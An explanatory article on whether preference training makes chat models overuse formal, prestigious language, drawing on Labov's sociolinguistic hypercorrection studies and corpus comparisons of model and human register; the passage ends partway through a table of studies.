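# Do preference-trained language models hypercorrect toward prestigious language?

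## What does the question ask, and how does preference training work?

Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text from a very large collection of it. Later, in preference training, developers adjust a model to produce answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, choose over alternatives. Critics of the resulting prose have borrowed an idea from sociolinguistics, the study of language in society. Speakers who feel unsure of their own speech sometimes use a prestigious form more often than the prestigious group itself does, as William Labov found among lower-middle-class New Yorkers in the 1960s. Linguists call this hypercorrection, a word whose older sense is the misapplication of a rule of correctness, as in "between you and I". The hypothesis about chat models is that raters favour language that sounds more educated than their own writing, and that training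 then pushes the model even further in that direction. *Model Style Is So Cringe*, a teacher's essay on student writing, lists "elevates" and "resonates" among the symptoms and cites an argument by Tom Juzek and Zina Ward that training can turn raters' mild preferences into conspicuous habits.

Suppose someone asks why bread dough rises. A plain answer would be: "Yeast eats the sugar in the dough and gives off gas. The dough traps the gas and swells." An elevated answer would be: "Yeast consumes the sugars present within the dough and liberates gas; the dough, retaining this gas, undergoes expansion." Both give the same facts in the same order. One rater might choose the plain version because it is quicker to read, while another might choose the elevated one because it sounds like the work of someone who knows chemistry. The reason matters here as much as the choice, but the usual training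 data record only the choice.

### From base model to chat model

The training sequence starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with an executive order, a gambling law and a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also known as the RLHF Book, compares this with the reply of the chat model Tülu 3 405B, which named Bush, gave the dates of the presidency and stopped. A base model has no settled register of its own and continues in the style of the text it is given, whether that is a forum quarrel or a journal abstract.

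Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the text predictor answer questions. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate those answers token by token. The original recipe is that of OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the SFT stage, which used some 13,000 prompts. The same contractors also compared the model's answers, so InstructGPT was trained on the raters' own prose before it was trained on their preferences. Developers have since replaced much of that human writing with model-generated answers. According to Lambert, most of Tülu 3's roughly one million SFT examples are synthetic and come from models such as GPT-4o. A new model can therefore pick up an elevated register from an older one before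 any rater has compared answers, which makes it harder to attribute that register to the raters.

The next step is to collect paired comparisons, in which the model produces several answers to one prompt and a rater says which is better. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs, for about 33,000 prompts. Any two raters agreed about 73% of the time. OpenAI revised its guidance to raters during the project, but the version for the final evaluations gives "Writing in clear language" as its first example of helpful behaviour and warns against long or rambling answers. If anything, this guidance favours the plain answer about bread, so a rater's preference for the elevated one would have to come from something else.

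The chosen answer also only has to be better than the others shown, as Lambert points out, and all of them may be wrong. If the better-informed answers in a batch happen to be more formal, raters will choose many formal answers even if no rater cares about formality.

A reward model turns these choices into a score for any answer, including answers that no rater has seen. Developers usually build it from the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward *r*. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a rater chooses A is

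$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

Suppose the elevated answer about bread gets a reward of 1.4 and the plain one gets 1.0. Since *e* to the power 1.4 is about 4.06 and *e* to the power 1.0 is about 2.72, the elevated answer's chance of winning is 4.06 divided by their sum, 6.78, or 60%. Only the gap of 0.4 matters, so rewards of 101.4 and 101.0 would give the same 60%. The chance is 50% with no gap, 73% with a gap of 1, and 88% with a gap of 2. The gap can also be calculated from raters' choices, because it equals the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters pick the elevated answer in 55 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 55/45, about 0.2.

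In *Lecture 2* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". For the question of register, the main problem is that a reward model gives only one number. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, together with the rater's psychology and culture, as things the model compresses into that number. Nobody can tell from a score gap of 0.4 whether raters liked the vocabulary, the rhythm or the impression of expertise.

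In the last step of the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model answers more prompts and the reward model scores the answers, so no rater needs to read them. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. If elevated verbs raise the score, the algorithm makes them more likely too, regardless of why the raters chose the answers they did.

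In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, takes the same kind of pairs and directly raises the model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the reward is now implicit in how much likelier an answer has become than it was in a frozen copy of the starting model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits the method with simpler implementation and more stable training. If the comparisons favor elevated wording, however, the model can learn that bias through DPO as well as through RLHF.

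Recent training recipes have more stages. Lambert describes DeepSeek R1's recipe as having four stages, most of them devoted to reasoning, with reward models for general preferences used only in the last. Some developers in 2026 train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. AI systems also supply part of the preference data, and Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. A finding about OpenAI's 40 contractors in 2022 may therefore not hold for a model released this year.

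### What counts as prestigious language

A register is a variety of language tied to a situation, such as academic prose or casual chat. Biber and Conrad, in *Register, Genre, and Style*, stress that registers differ in how often features occur, and that very few have words or structures found in no other register. Conversation and news reports both contain nouns and pronouns, but pronouns are more common in conversation and nouns are more common in news. A single "delve" therefore proves nothing about a text, and the evidence has to be a rate compared with the rate in other texts with the same purpose. They also hold that register features serve a function. For example, "you" and questions are common in conversation because two people are talking to each other.

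A prestige register is one that people associate with education or high social standing, whatever its practical merits. Whether its features are useful or ornamental depends on the context. Biber and Conrad mention non-native speakers whom others criticise for sounding too much "like a book" when they talk, although the same sentences might do well in a term paper. *Model Style Is So Cringe* describes a related case from the classroom. When some international students were warned against phrases that sounded like a chat model, they replied that this was how they had learned to write academic English. This suggests that the register is older than the models and that people object to how heavily it is used.

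Studies of elevated language often mix four features that can vary separately:

- Formality is a matter of complete sentences, few contractions and an impersonal tone.
- Rare vocabulary is a matter of word frequency, as with "liberates" for "gives off".
- Jargon is the vocabulary of a trade or discipline, and it can carry information. "Fermentation" names a particular process, which "eats the sugar" does not.
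- Assertiveness is how sure the writer sounds.

Formal writing doesn't have to use rare words or sound assertive. A parking notice can be formal in common words, and a research article is formal but full of hedges, while "It's the yeast, obviously" is assertive and informal. These distinctions matter when a study reports that raters preferred the "more sophisticated" text, because raters who favor jargon may want precision, and those who favor assertiveness may want a straight answer. Rare words that add no information are a better test of whether raters favor prestigious language.

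### Four levels to compare

The full claim that a model hypercorrects compares four rates of the same feature. In this example, the feature is elevated verbs per thousand words. Own usage is how often raters use these verbs when writing for a comparable purpose, such as answering the same question. The rewarded level is how often the verbs appear in the answer raters judge best among answers with the same content. The model level is how often the trained model uses them. Target usage is how often skilled, high-status writers use them in the same genre.

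If the rewarded level is above own usage, raters reward more than they use. If the model level is above the rewarded level, the model has gone past what raters want. If the model level is above target usage, the model outdoes the skilled writers themselves, and that is hypercorrection proper. These gaps need not occur together, as some invented rates show:

| What happened | Own usage | Rewarded level | Target usage | Model level |
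|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters recognise good prose and the model supplies it | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Raters want too much and the model obliges | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Raters want the right amount and training overshoots | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Training overshoots the raters but stays below skilled writers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

In both middle rows, the final model uses twice as many elevated verbs as a skilled writer. If the raters want too many, the remedy is different raters or better instructions, but if training overshoots what they want, the fault is in the optimisation. Counting words in model text and expert text cannot distinguish these cases, because it does not measure the rewarded level.

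A separate condition is that greater helpfulness or accuracy must not explain the reward, and counting words cannot settle whether it does. Lambert illustrates comparison data with two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected one mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff". The preferred answer is more formal, but it is also the only one that explains anything. In another of Lambert's examples, the bare answer "Paris" loses to a longer one that adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. Both choices are sensible, but a reward model fitted to many such pairs could learn to reward formality or length for its own sake. To test whether raters prefer the wording itself, a researcher needs pairs like the one about bread, where the facts do not change.

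Raters can reward more prestigious language than they use without making a mistake. People can usually tell a good answer from a bad one long before they can write a good one, and Lambert gives this as a core reason why preference data work so well. If raters could only prefer what they would have written, comparisons would add little to example answers. Biber and Conrad observe that most people read more than they write, and they distinguish receptive mastery of a variety from productive mastery. A rater who would have typed "the yeast makes gas and it puffs up" may still recognize a well-made explanation, and may be right to prefer it. In the first row of the table, raters reward three times as much prestigious language as they use, which is exactly the amount skilled writers use.

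The same gap could also come from linguistic insecurity, the distance between how people speak or write and what they believe to be correct. An insecure rater distrusts a plain sentence because it resembles their own and chooses a grander one that explains no more. Raters' own usage and the level they reward would look the same under either explanation. We could tell the two apart by testing whether raters still choose the elevated version when it adds nothing, and whether they keep choosing it when it uses elevated language more often than skilled writers do.

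## What did sociolinguists find out about hypercorrection and linguistic insecurity?

The suspicion that insecure people overvalue grand language comes from research on pronunciation. Hypercorrection in the older sense means using a correct form where the rule doesn't call for it. For example, a child who learns to say "you and I went" takes "you and I" to be proper everywhere, and years later says "between you and I", where the rule calls for "me". One example is enough to show this kind of hypercorrection if everyone accepts the rule, but not everyone accepts this one. The grammarians Rodney Huddleston and Geoffrey Pullum observe that undisputed speakers of Standard English constantly say things like "They invited Sandy and I".

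Hypercorrection in the quantitative sense is the excessive use of a form that isn't wrong in itself, such as the r a New Yorker pronounces in "car" or the word "elevates" in a model's writing. To detect it, a researcher has to measure how often both the speakers and the prestigious group use the form in the same situations. Labov (1964), in *The Social Stratification of English in New York City*, did so for several sounds, most famously the r in "car".

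### How the lower middle class overtook the class above

Many New Yorkers of the time dropped the r after a vowel, in words such as "car", "four" and "hard". Pronouncing the r was newer and more prestigious, and Labov dated its rise to about the Second World War.

The main results come from 81 adult native New Yorkers on the Lower East Side of Manhattan. They were placed on a ten-point class scale, from 0 to 9, by adding scores of 0 to 3 for occupation, education and income. Scores of 6 to 8 counted as lower middle class. For example, a clerk (2 points) who had finished high school (2) and earned more than the neighbourhood's median but less than the nation's (2) scored 6. Upper middle class meant a score of 9, which required a professional or managerial job, at least some college and an income above the national median. The study doesn't include the upper class, who did not live in the neighbourhood.

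Labov compared five styles of speech, ordered from least to most attention paid to pronunciation. The first, casual speech, was the hardest to record, because a stranger with a tape recorder makes people careful. Labov listened for it when people opened a beer, answered the telephone or shouted at their children. He also asked whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed, since telling such a story could distract them from how they were speaking. The second style, careful speech, was how people normally answered interview questions. In the other three, they read aloud a story, then lists of words, and finally minimal pairs, which are words that differ in only one sound. For many New Yorkers, "guard" and "god" differed only in the r, if at all, so someone reading them side by side could hardly avoid paying attention to it.

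The scores below are percentages of the possible r's that speakers pronounced.

| Class group | Casual speech | Careful speech | Reading aloud | Word lists | Minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (0–2) | 2.5 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 23.5 | 49.5 |
| Working (3–5) | 4 | 12.5 | 21 | 35 | 55 |
| Middle (6–9) | 12.5 | 25 | 29 | 55.5 | 70 |

Every group pronounced more r's at each step towards formality. The classes stayed in the same order when Labov treated the middle class as one group, but not when he split it in two. In casual speech the lower middle class scored only 4, much like the working class, while the upper middle class scored 18. The lower middle class was still behind when people read the story aloud, but it moved ahead on the word lists and reached 78 on minimal pairs. The middle class as a whole averaged 70 on minimal pairs, so the upper middle class must have scored below 70.

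This crossing of the lines is the classic case of quantitative hypercorrection, but summaries often leave out its limits. The lower middle class group had only 19 people and the upper middle class group 11. More importantly, the lower middle class overtook the upper middle class only when reading isolated words, never in connected speech. Labov drew the isolated-word part of the graph with dotted lines because it mainly shows the pronunciation speakers aim for, rather than the one they reliably produce. Chat models, by contrast, are said to overshoot in running prose.

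*The Social Stratification of (r) in New York City Department Stores* (Labov, 1972) describes a quicker study that didn't use interviews. Labov asked 264 employees of three stores the way to a department on the fourth floor, then said "Excuse me?", which usually got them to repeat the answer with emphasis. At Saks, the most expensive store, staff pronounced the r of "floor" 63% of the time at first and 64% when they repeated it. At Macy's the figure rose from 44% to 61%, and at Kleins, the cheapest, from 8% to 18%. Labov concluded that Saks employees had more security "in a linguistic sense". Macy's staff shifted the most but still didn't pass Saks, so people can try to use a prestigious form without hypercorrecting.

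### Measuring insecurity

Labov used a separate test, the Index of Linguistic Insecurity, to see whether insecurity went with the crossing of the lines. A person hears two pronunciations of each of eighteen words, including "February", "often", "vase", "aunt" and "tomato". For each word, they circle the pronunciation they think is correct, then tick the one they usually use. Their score is the number of words for which the two choices differ. Someone who thinks "Feb-roo-ary" is correct but reports usually saying "Feb-yoo-ary", and has no other mismatch, scores 1.

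The researcher doesn't need to decide which pronunciation is really correct, because the index compares two things that people believe: what is right, and what they do. A study of raters would need the same comparison, since a rater can also hold one form to be better and use another. These are the percentages of each class at each level of the index:

| Class | No mismatches | 1–2 mismatches | 3–7 mismatches | 8–13 mismatches |
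|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower class (16 people) | 44 | 25 | 12 | 19 |
| Working class (28 people) | 50 | 21 | 25 | 4 |
| Lower middle class (19 people) | 16 | 16 | 58 | 10 |
| Upper middle class (10 people) | 20 | 70 | 10 | 0 |

About two-thirds of the lower middle class had three or more mismatches, compared with a tenth of the upper middle class and roughly three in ten of the other classes. Women averaged 3.6 mismatches and men 2.1. The lower middle class, which overshot on the r, also most often thought its own speech incorrect. This is the main evidence that insecurity causes hypercorrection.

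A score of zero is hard to interpret. Half of the working class scored zero, compared with only a fifth of the upper middle class, but it would be odd to conclude that working-class speakers were more confident. People score zero if they believe their own pronunciation is correct, whatever it is. Labov also found that most respondents disliked New York speech, including their own, and would have been flattered to hear that they did not sound like New Yorkers. Many of them must have had low scores on the index.

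The index also depends on people knowing how they talk, and they mostly don't. In another test, Labov played several pronunciations of a word and asked people to pick the one closest to their own. Only two or three of them chose correctly, and most picked the form they approved of. Someone who reports their own speech this way on the index will tick and circle the same pronunciation and look secure, even though a recording would show a large gap between how they talk and the form they approve of. So somebody would have to look at what raters write, not just ask them whether they write plainly.

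Later work raised further doubts about the index. In Winnipeg in 1984, Owens and Baker gave 80 people both the original index and a version with Canadian items. The lower middle class again had the highest scores on the Canadian version, and women again scored higher than men, but the differences between the sexes fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The same women averaged 2.23 mismatches on the New York list and 3.23 on the Canadian one, so the amount of insecurity measured depends a good deal on the choice of words. Dennis Preston, who reviewed forty years of research on the subject in 2013, has also shown that insecurity can be tied to region as well as class. Many Americans, including many Southerners, think a Southern accent sounds unsophisticated. A list of eighteen words can easily miss this kind of insecurity, because a person may think they say "vase"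 correctly and still be ashamed of their accent.

### What listeners rewarded

The index concerns people's own speech, so Labov used a separate test to find out what they respected in the speech of others. He played them 22 sentences read by five women and asked them to imagine that they were personnel managers. For each sentence, listeners marked the best job the speaker could hold, talking as she did, on a scale that ran from television personality down to factory worker and "none of these". The same voices recurred in mixed order, so Labov could compare how a listener rated a woman when she pronounced every r and when she dropped one. In one pair, a woman read the same sentence about a dog that ran in front of a car, pronouncing every r in one reading and dropping only the r in "hard" in the other.

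None of the 42 listeners aged 18 to 39 rated a speaker higher when she dropped an r, and 62% of those over 40 never did either. The results barely differed by class, although stricter scoring showed some difference. Most people in the listeners' city pronounced hardly any r's in casual speech, so the listeners were rewarding far more r's than they used. They need not have been confused about their own interests, since the question was about jobs and employers did care about r's.

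People who use a low-status form more often even seem to be more sensitive to it. Men said "dis" and "dat" for "this" and "that" much more than women did. Yet only 9% of the men, compared with 30% of the women, failed to rate a speaker with clear *th* sounds above one without them. Labov concluded that people who use such forms know the common norm well and have other reasons for using them.

One result in the same test suggests that insecure people do not necessarily reward overshooting. Careful New Yorkers tried to correct the vowel in words like "bad" and "ask", and one of the recorded women read a sentence with the corrected vowel. Of the lower-middle-class listeners, the group most given to hypercorrection, 13 rated her lower on this sentence than on her earlier, neutral one, and 5 rated her higher. Some said that she sounded unnatural or was trying too hard. According to Labov, most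 of those who rated her lower used the same vowel themselves when they read aloud or went through a word list. He acknowledged that her vowel was rather tense and that a slip on the word "fast" might have counted against her.

### Covert prestige and other causes

Labov acknowledged that a scale of jobs measures only the kind of prestige that employers recognise. Working-class men in New York associated their casual speech with masculinity, and schoolchildren punished classmates who adopted middle-class pronunciation too early. In a later paper, *The linguistic consequences of being a lame*, Labov contrasted the overt norms of the dominant class with the "covert norms" of street culture, which keep working-class speech consistent much as the public schools maintained the British upper-class accent.

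Peter Trudgill measured this in Norwich, in the east of England. In a study published in 1972, he recorded people's pronunciation and then asked them which forms they used. New Yorkers had mostly claimed to speak better than they did. In Norwich, about half of the men claimed a less prestigious vowel in words like "ear" than the one he had recorded, while about two-thirds of the women claimed a more prestigious one. Trudgill called the appeal of low-status speech covert prestige. If it also applies to writing, some raters will privately like plain or rough language, but this may not show when they judge answers for an employer who has given them written guidelines. Their task is more like a personnel manager's assessment of job applicants than a chat among friends.

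Covert prestige complicates the idea that everyone aspires to the same way of speaking. Insecurity may also not be the reason the lower middle class used more prestige forms than the class above. The evidence compares a group's average on one test with its average on another, so it doesn't show that the individuals with the highest scores on the insecurity index pronounced the most r's. Ambition could produce both results, because people who expect to rise socially have reason to learn the forms of the class they hope to join and know they have not yet mastered them. Owens and Baker favoured a related explanation, that people adopt the attitudes of the class above before their own usage catches up, but they admitted that they would need a measure of their respondents' ambitions to test it.

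Language change may also explain the overshoot. The lower middle class overshot on r, a new norm that was spreading through the city, but Labov found no crossing of class lines on *th*, where the norms were old and stable. A general anxiety about speech should have affected both. The comparison is not quite fair, because middle-class speakers already said "thing" and "this" in the standard way nearly all the time when reading, so they had little room to go further. Still, it suggests that people overshoot most easily when a form is new enough that they are unsure how much the prestigious group uses it.

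In 1984 Allan Bell questioned the role of attention, arguing that people change their style mainly to suit their audience and that attention to speech is secondary. On this account, the New Yorkers who read out word lists were responding to an educated interviewer who plainly cared about pronunciation. The figures are the same under either explanation, but it is easier to test by experiment whether speakers worry about what their audience thinks than whether they feel generally insecure.

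### Low status and jargon

Zachariah Brown, Eric Anicich and Adam Galinsky ran such experiments on word choice, which is closer to the case of chat models, and published nine studies in 2020. *People use jargon to make up for their low standing* (Warren, 2020) describes one in which business students took part in what they believed was a competition to pitch a start-up. Each student chose between two equivalent descriptions of the company, one with the phrase "a first mover advantage" and the other about becoming one of the first companies to do something. The researchers told some students that their rivals were recent graduates who had already founded companies, which gave the students low status by comparison, and told the others that their rivals were undergraduates. In the low-status group, 41% chose the version with the jargon, compared with 29% in the high-status group.

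Labov could only observe people who already belonged to different classes. Here all the participants were MBA students, and the researchers varied only the group the students believed they were in, so the twelve-point difference can count as an effect of status. The effect is modest, since 59% of the low-status students still chose plain English.

A further experiment gave people more freedom to choose their own words. Participants chatted online in pairs, and one person in each pair played a researcher presenting work at a conference. The researcher's notes gave each idea in both jargon and plain words, such as "bi-pedal locomotion" and "two legged walking movements". Some researchers were told that they worked at a small community college and that others in the field looked down on them, while the rest were told that they were respected members of an Ivy League university. Warren reports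 that the low-status researchers used significantly more jargon when answering their partner's questions.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. According to Columbia Business School, where Galinsky teaches, the team examined the titles of 64,000 dissertations and master's theses and found more complex language and more acronyms in those from lower-ranked universities. Galinsky, Brown and Anicich (2024), in *Local and Global Status Insecurities Independently Predict Compensatory Jargon Use*, later found that the standing of an author's institution and the author's rank among the co-authors each independently predicted jargon use in the titles of conference posters. A junior author at a famous university may therefore also have a reason to use jargon.

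To study the motive, the team asked people to imagine themselves as a high-status or low-status researcher, choose between two titles for a talk, and explain their choice. Those in the low-status role thought more about how the audience would judge them, and this concern statistically accounted for part of their preference for jargon. Columbia Business School reports that the three studies of motive had more than 1,100 participants, and the four studies that tested the basic effect had another 1,500. Stressing the importance of being understood reduced the excess jargon. A similar instruction might restrain a taste for jargon in the raters who judge text for preference training, and OpenAI's 2022 guidance to its raters did stress clear language.

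These experiments are the closest to quantitative hypercorrection in written language, since lower-status people used more of a supposedly high-status form than higher-status people did. But they all concern people choosing words to represent themselves. A rater comparing two answers about bread dough isn't doing that, and has much less reason to worry about looking ignorant. Warren points out that the studies also leave open whether jargon impresses anyone. Brown mentions other work by the team in which audiences were more likely to dismiss the same words as jargon when they came from a low-status person. If readers generally react like that, low-status writers don't get the benefit they seek from jargon, and we should not expect raters to reward it.

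### From speakers to models

The New Yorkers in Labov's study both held a norm and adjusted their own speech towards it. In preference training, the raters hold the norm and the model produces the language. The model is under no social pressure to speak well, so any linguistic insecurity in the process must come from the raters and reach the model through their choices.

The finding about listeners therefore transfers most directly to language models. People of every class gave higher marks to speech with the r pronounced, though most of them seldom pronounced it in casual talk. This pattern isn't specific to pronunciation, so raters quite likely reward language that differs from their own. That difference wouldn't show that the raters were insecure, because young listeners in the relatively secure upper middle class also rewarded the r.

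Attention to wording may also affect how people judge a model's answers. In New York, the lower middle class used the prestige form, a pronounced r, in 4% of cases when talking casually and 78% when comparing pairs of words such as "god" and "guard", which differ only in the r. Similarly, a rater comparing two answers with the same facts has little to go on except the wording, while someone who reads a single answer to learn why dough rises hardly notices how it is worded. If readers' tastes shift in the same direction as the New Yorkers' speech, side-by-side comparisons will overstate how much prestigious language people want in ordinary use. This is a conjecture, since the New York figures are for speaking, not reading.

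The explanation of the overshoot transfers least well to language models. Lower-middle-class speakers overshot the class above them through their own efforts, but a model can overshoot its raters without anyone intending it. Suppose raters compared only answers with one, two or three elevated verbs per thousand words, and usually chose those with three because they happened to be better informed. A reward model could learn from this that more elevated verbs are better, and score an answer with six even higher, although no rater has seen such an answer. The trained model would then overshoot for a purely statistical reason, even if every rater were a confident writer with plain tastes. On a graph, its line would cross that of skilled writers, just as the line for the lower middle class crossed that of the class above it. The raters might well react to the answer with six like the New Yorkers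 who heard the corrected vowel and thought the speaker was trying too hard.

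## Do trained models write more formally than people, and at which training stage?

Linguists measure the register of a written text by counting many features together, because no single feature is enough, as one sound was when Labov tracked New Yorkers' changes of style. In the standard method, which Douglas Biber published in 1988, a program counts 67 features, including contractions, first-person pronouns, passives, relative clauses and average word length.

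Biber ran these counts on texts from 23 registers and used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to find features that rise and fall together. For example, texts with many contractions also tend to have many first-person pronouns and few nouns. The analysis produced six groups of features, called dimensions, which Biber named after what their features usually do. The first dimension runs from involved language, such as conversation, to informational language, such as academic prose. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature rates. On the first, contractions have a weight of 0.90, first-person pronouns 0.74, prepositions −0.54 and nouns −0.80, so a low score means dense, impersonal prose.

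The two answers about bread dough show what the method detects. Both have 18 words, but the plain one averages 3.8 letters per word and the elevated one 5.6. The elevated answer also contains a present participial clause (a clause built on an *-ing* verb, here "retaining this gas") and a nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective, here "expansion"). But choosing "liberates" over "gives off" affects the counts mainly through word length. Biber's features therefore measure formal grammar well but rare or showy vocabulary poorly.

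### How chat models differ from human writers

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared language models' continuations of 12,000 English texts with what the human authors had written next. The texts ranged from academic articles and news to fiction, blogs, podcasts and film scripts. The researchers gave each model about 500 words of a text and asked for another 500 in the same style, tone and diction. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and chat versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

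GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, "that" clauses as subjects at 2.6 times, and nominalisations at 2.1 times. The difference for nominalisations was 1.23 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. The chat versions of Llama 3 tended in the same direction. They all wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal text.

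Dense prose isn't necessarily formal in every respect. GPT-4o used passives with no stated agent ("mistakes were made"), which are common in academic writing, at about half the human rate. In Biber's original data, present participial clauses tended to occur with past-tense storytelling, and one of GPT-4o's comes from an account of a wrestling match ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring"). GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 150 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" was in 23% of its outputs. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but conspicuous in other genres, so some of what critics find pretentious may be literary language used in the wrong genre.

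The base versions of Llama 3 used most features at close to the human rate, and the larger chat models came no closer to that rate than the smaller ones. So the style doesn't simply come from the pretraining text, and it doesn't lessen as models grow. Juzek and Ward's comparison of word frequencies in base and chat versions of Llama also supports this.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on 16 models in English and Czech, using Biber's dimensions instead of single features. They compared each model's shift with the shift between two consecutive parts of the same human text, because people also change style within a text. In English, the human writing became 1.5 points more informational on the first dimension from one part to the next.

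Most models moved further towards informational prose than that. All of them moved towards explicit reference, which is marked by nominalisations and phrases like "the person to whom" rather than words like "here" and "yesterday". Most also moved away from the abstract, passive-heavy style of technical writing, which fits GPT-4o's low use of passives. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched people most closely, with continuations about as close to the human ones as one part of a human text is to the next. GPT-4.5, by contrast, continued a plain-spoken memoir about hope with "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" that was "brave, grounding, life-giving".

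Averages over many genres can mislead. Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version for plain text completion and found that the differences on the first two dimensions came mainly from fiction, while press and academic texts hardly differed. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, also made a large difference. With the long system prompt that ChatGPT used at the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with a short prompt, so some of a chat product's register comes from its instructions rather than its training.

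The models' texts differed from the human texts much more in Czech than in English. Even the best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, differed about as much as the worst models did in English. The models' Czech was more factual and less directly addressed to a reader than the human texts. But the models did not shift consistently in either direction on the Czech dimension that runs from spontaneous to prepared language, where a general pull towards formality should have shown up.

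A model given 500 words by a human author only needs to continue in the same style. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead gave seven open chat models a description of the writing task, such as the title and abstract of a research paper, and asked for the text itself. They collected 600 texts per model in each of five genres: conversation, research papers, BBC news, wikiHow instructions and Reddit stories.

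Their measure of distance is zero only when two sets of texts have the same pattern of Biber's features. Two samples of human texts rarely differed by more than about 0.0025, and every model differed from the human texts by more than that in every register. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually reduced the distance only a little. A simple classifier using only the feature counts could tell human from model texts with 95% accuracy for research papers and news, and 99% for conversation.

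All seven models used longer words than people did in all five registers. They also used more nominalisations and present participial clauses, except for the Qwen models when writing stories. In conversation they used more pied piping, which moves a preposition to the front of its clause, as in "the friend with whom I went" for "the friend I went with". Few people talk like that, so this comes close to using a prestige form in the wrong place. In research papers, however, the models split more infinitives than people did, although strict teachers once treated split infinitives as mistakes. They also used fewer nouns there, apart from nominalisations, so their prose isn't noun-heavy in every register.

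### The default register, and what happens to people's own prose

Most users don't specify a register when they ask a question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries or outcomes and to explain their reasoning first. The models did this either within a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video blog script, or in response to the question alone. Given only the question, they wrote in a formal, essay-like register, closer to the school essay than to the Reddit post or video script, and hedged more than in any other version. They used stock phrases most often in the question-only version and the news article, and about half as often in the two informal formats. Formality is thus a default that users can at least partly change. However, these texts were all deliberations about a choice, and answers to everyday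 questions may differ.

An older result suggests that this default may resemble encyclopedic writing. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared ChatGPT-3.5's writing with 50 college essays and 50 Wikipedia entries on the same topics. The model's essays were closer to the human Wikipedia entries than to the human essays in their use of common function words, such as "the" and "not". With one of two prompts, its essays and its encyclopedia entries were almost impossible to tell apart on the main dimension. Encyclopedias are impersonal and dense because they have to inform strangers, so a model could acquire their tone without anyone wanting to sound high-class.

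Models also shift other people's writing toward this register when they edit it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after receiving comments from an expert. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts using the same comments. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%, and GPT-5 Mini also used 27% more nouns. The students' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for only minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

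One student wrote that self-driving cars might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini changed this to "transforming what once seemed like futuristic fiction into a tangible reality", another present participial clause. The models' versions were less personal but contained more emotional words, both positive and negative.

In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o Mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily had about half as many pronouns as essays by people who wrote alone. The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the others were with theirs.

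### Comparisons with skilled writers

To show that a model exceeds target usage, a study has to compare it with skilled writers in the same genre rather than with students, because a model that moves away from a student's style may be moving towards an expert's. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) used Biber's features to separate student reports, model reports and expert writing in one subject. First-person pronouns, contractions and words like "well" and "anyway" were typical of the student reports from before chat models, and earlier research had found these features more common in novice than in expert writing. A model that deletes "I" and "can't" from a student's report may therefore be doing what a statistician would do. That explanation fits the essays on self-driving cars less well, because the students were writing an opinion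 piece for a local newspaper, and good columnists often say "I".

The comparisons differ a good deal in how much they reveal about target usage:

| Source | Human writers | Evidence about target usage |
|---|---|---|
| Reinhart and colleagues | Authors of academic, news and fiction texts; bloggers; speakers | Partial, because the main figures combine all of them |
| Milička and colleagues | Authors of published British texts, for the English part | Good, but mostly as averages over genres |
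| Nieth and colleagues | Researchers and BBC journalists; also amateurs and speakers | Good for research papers and news |
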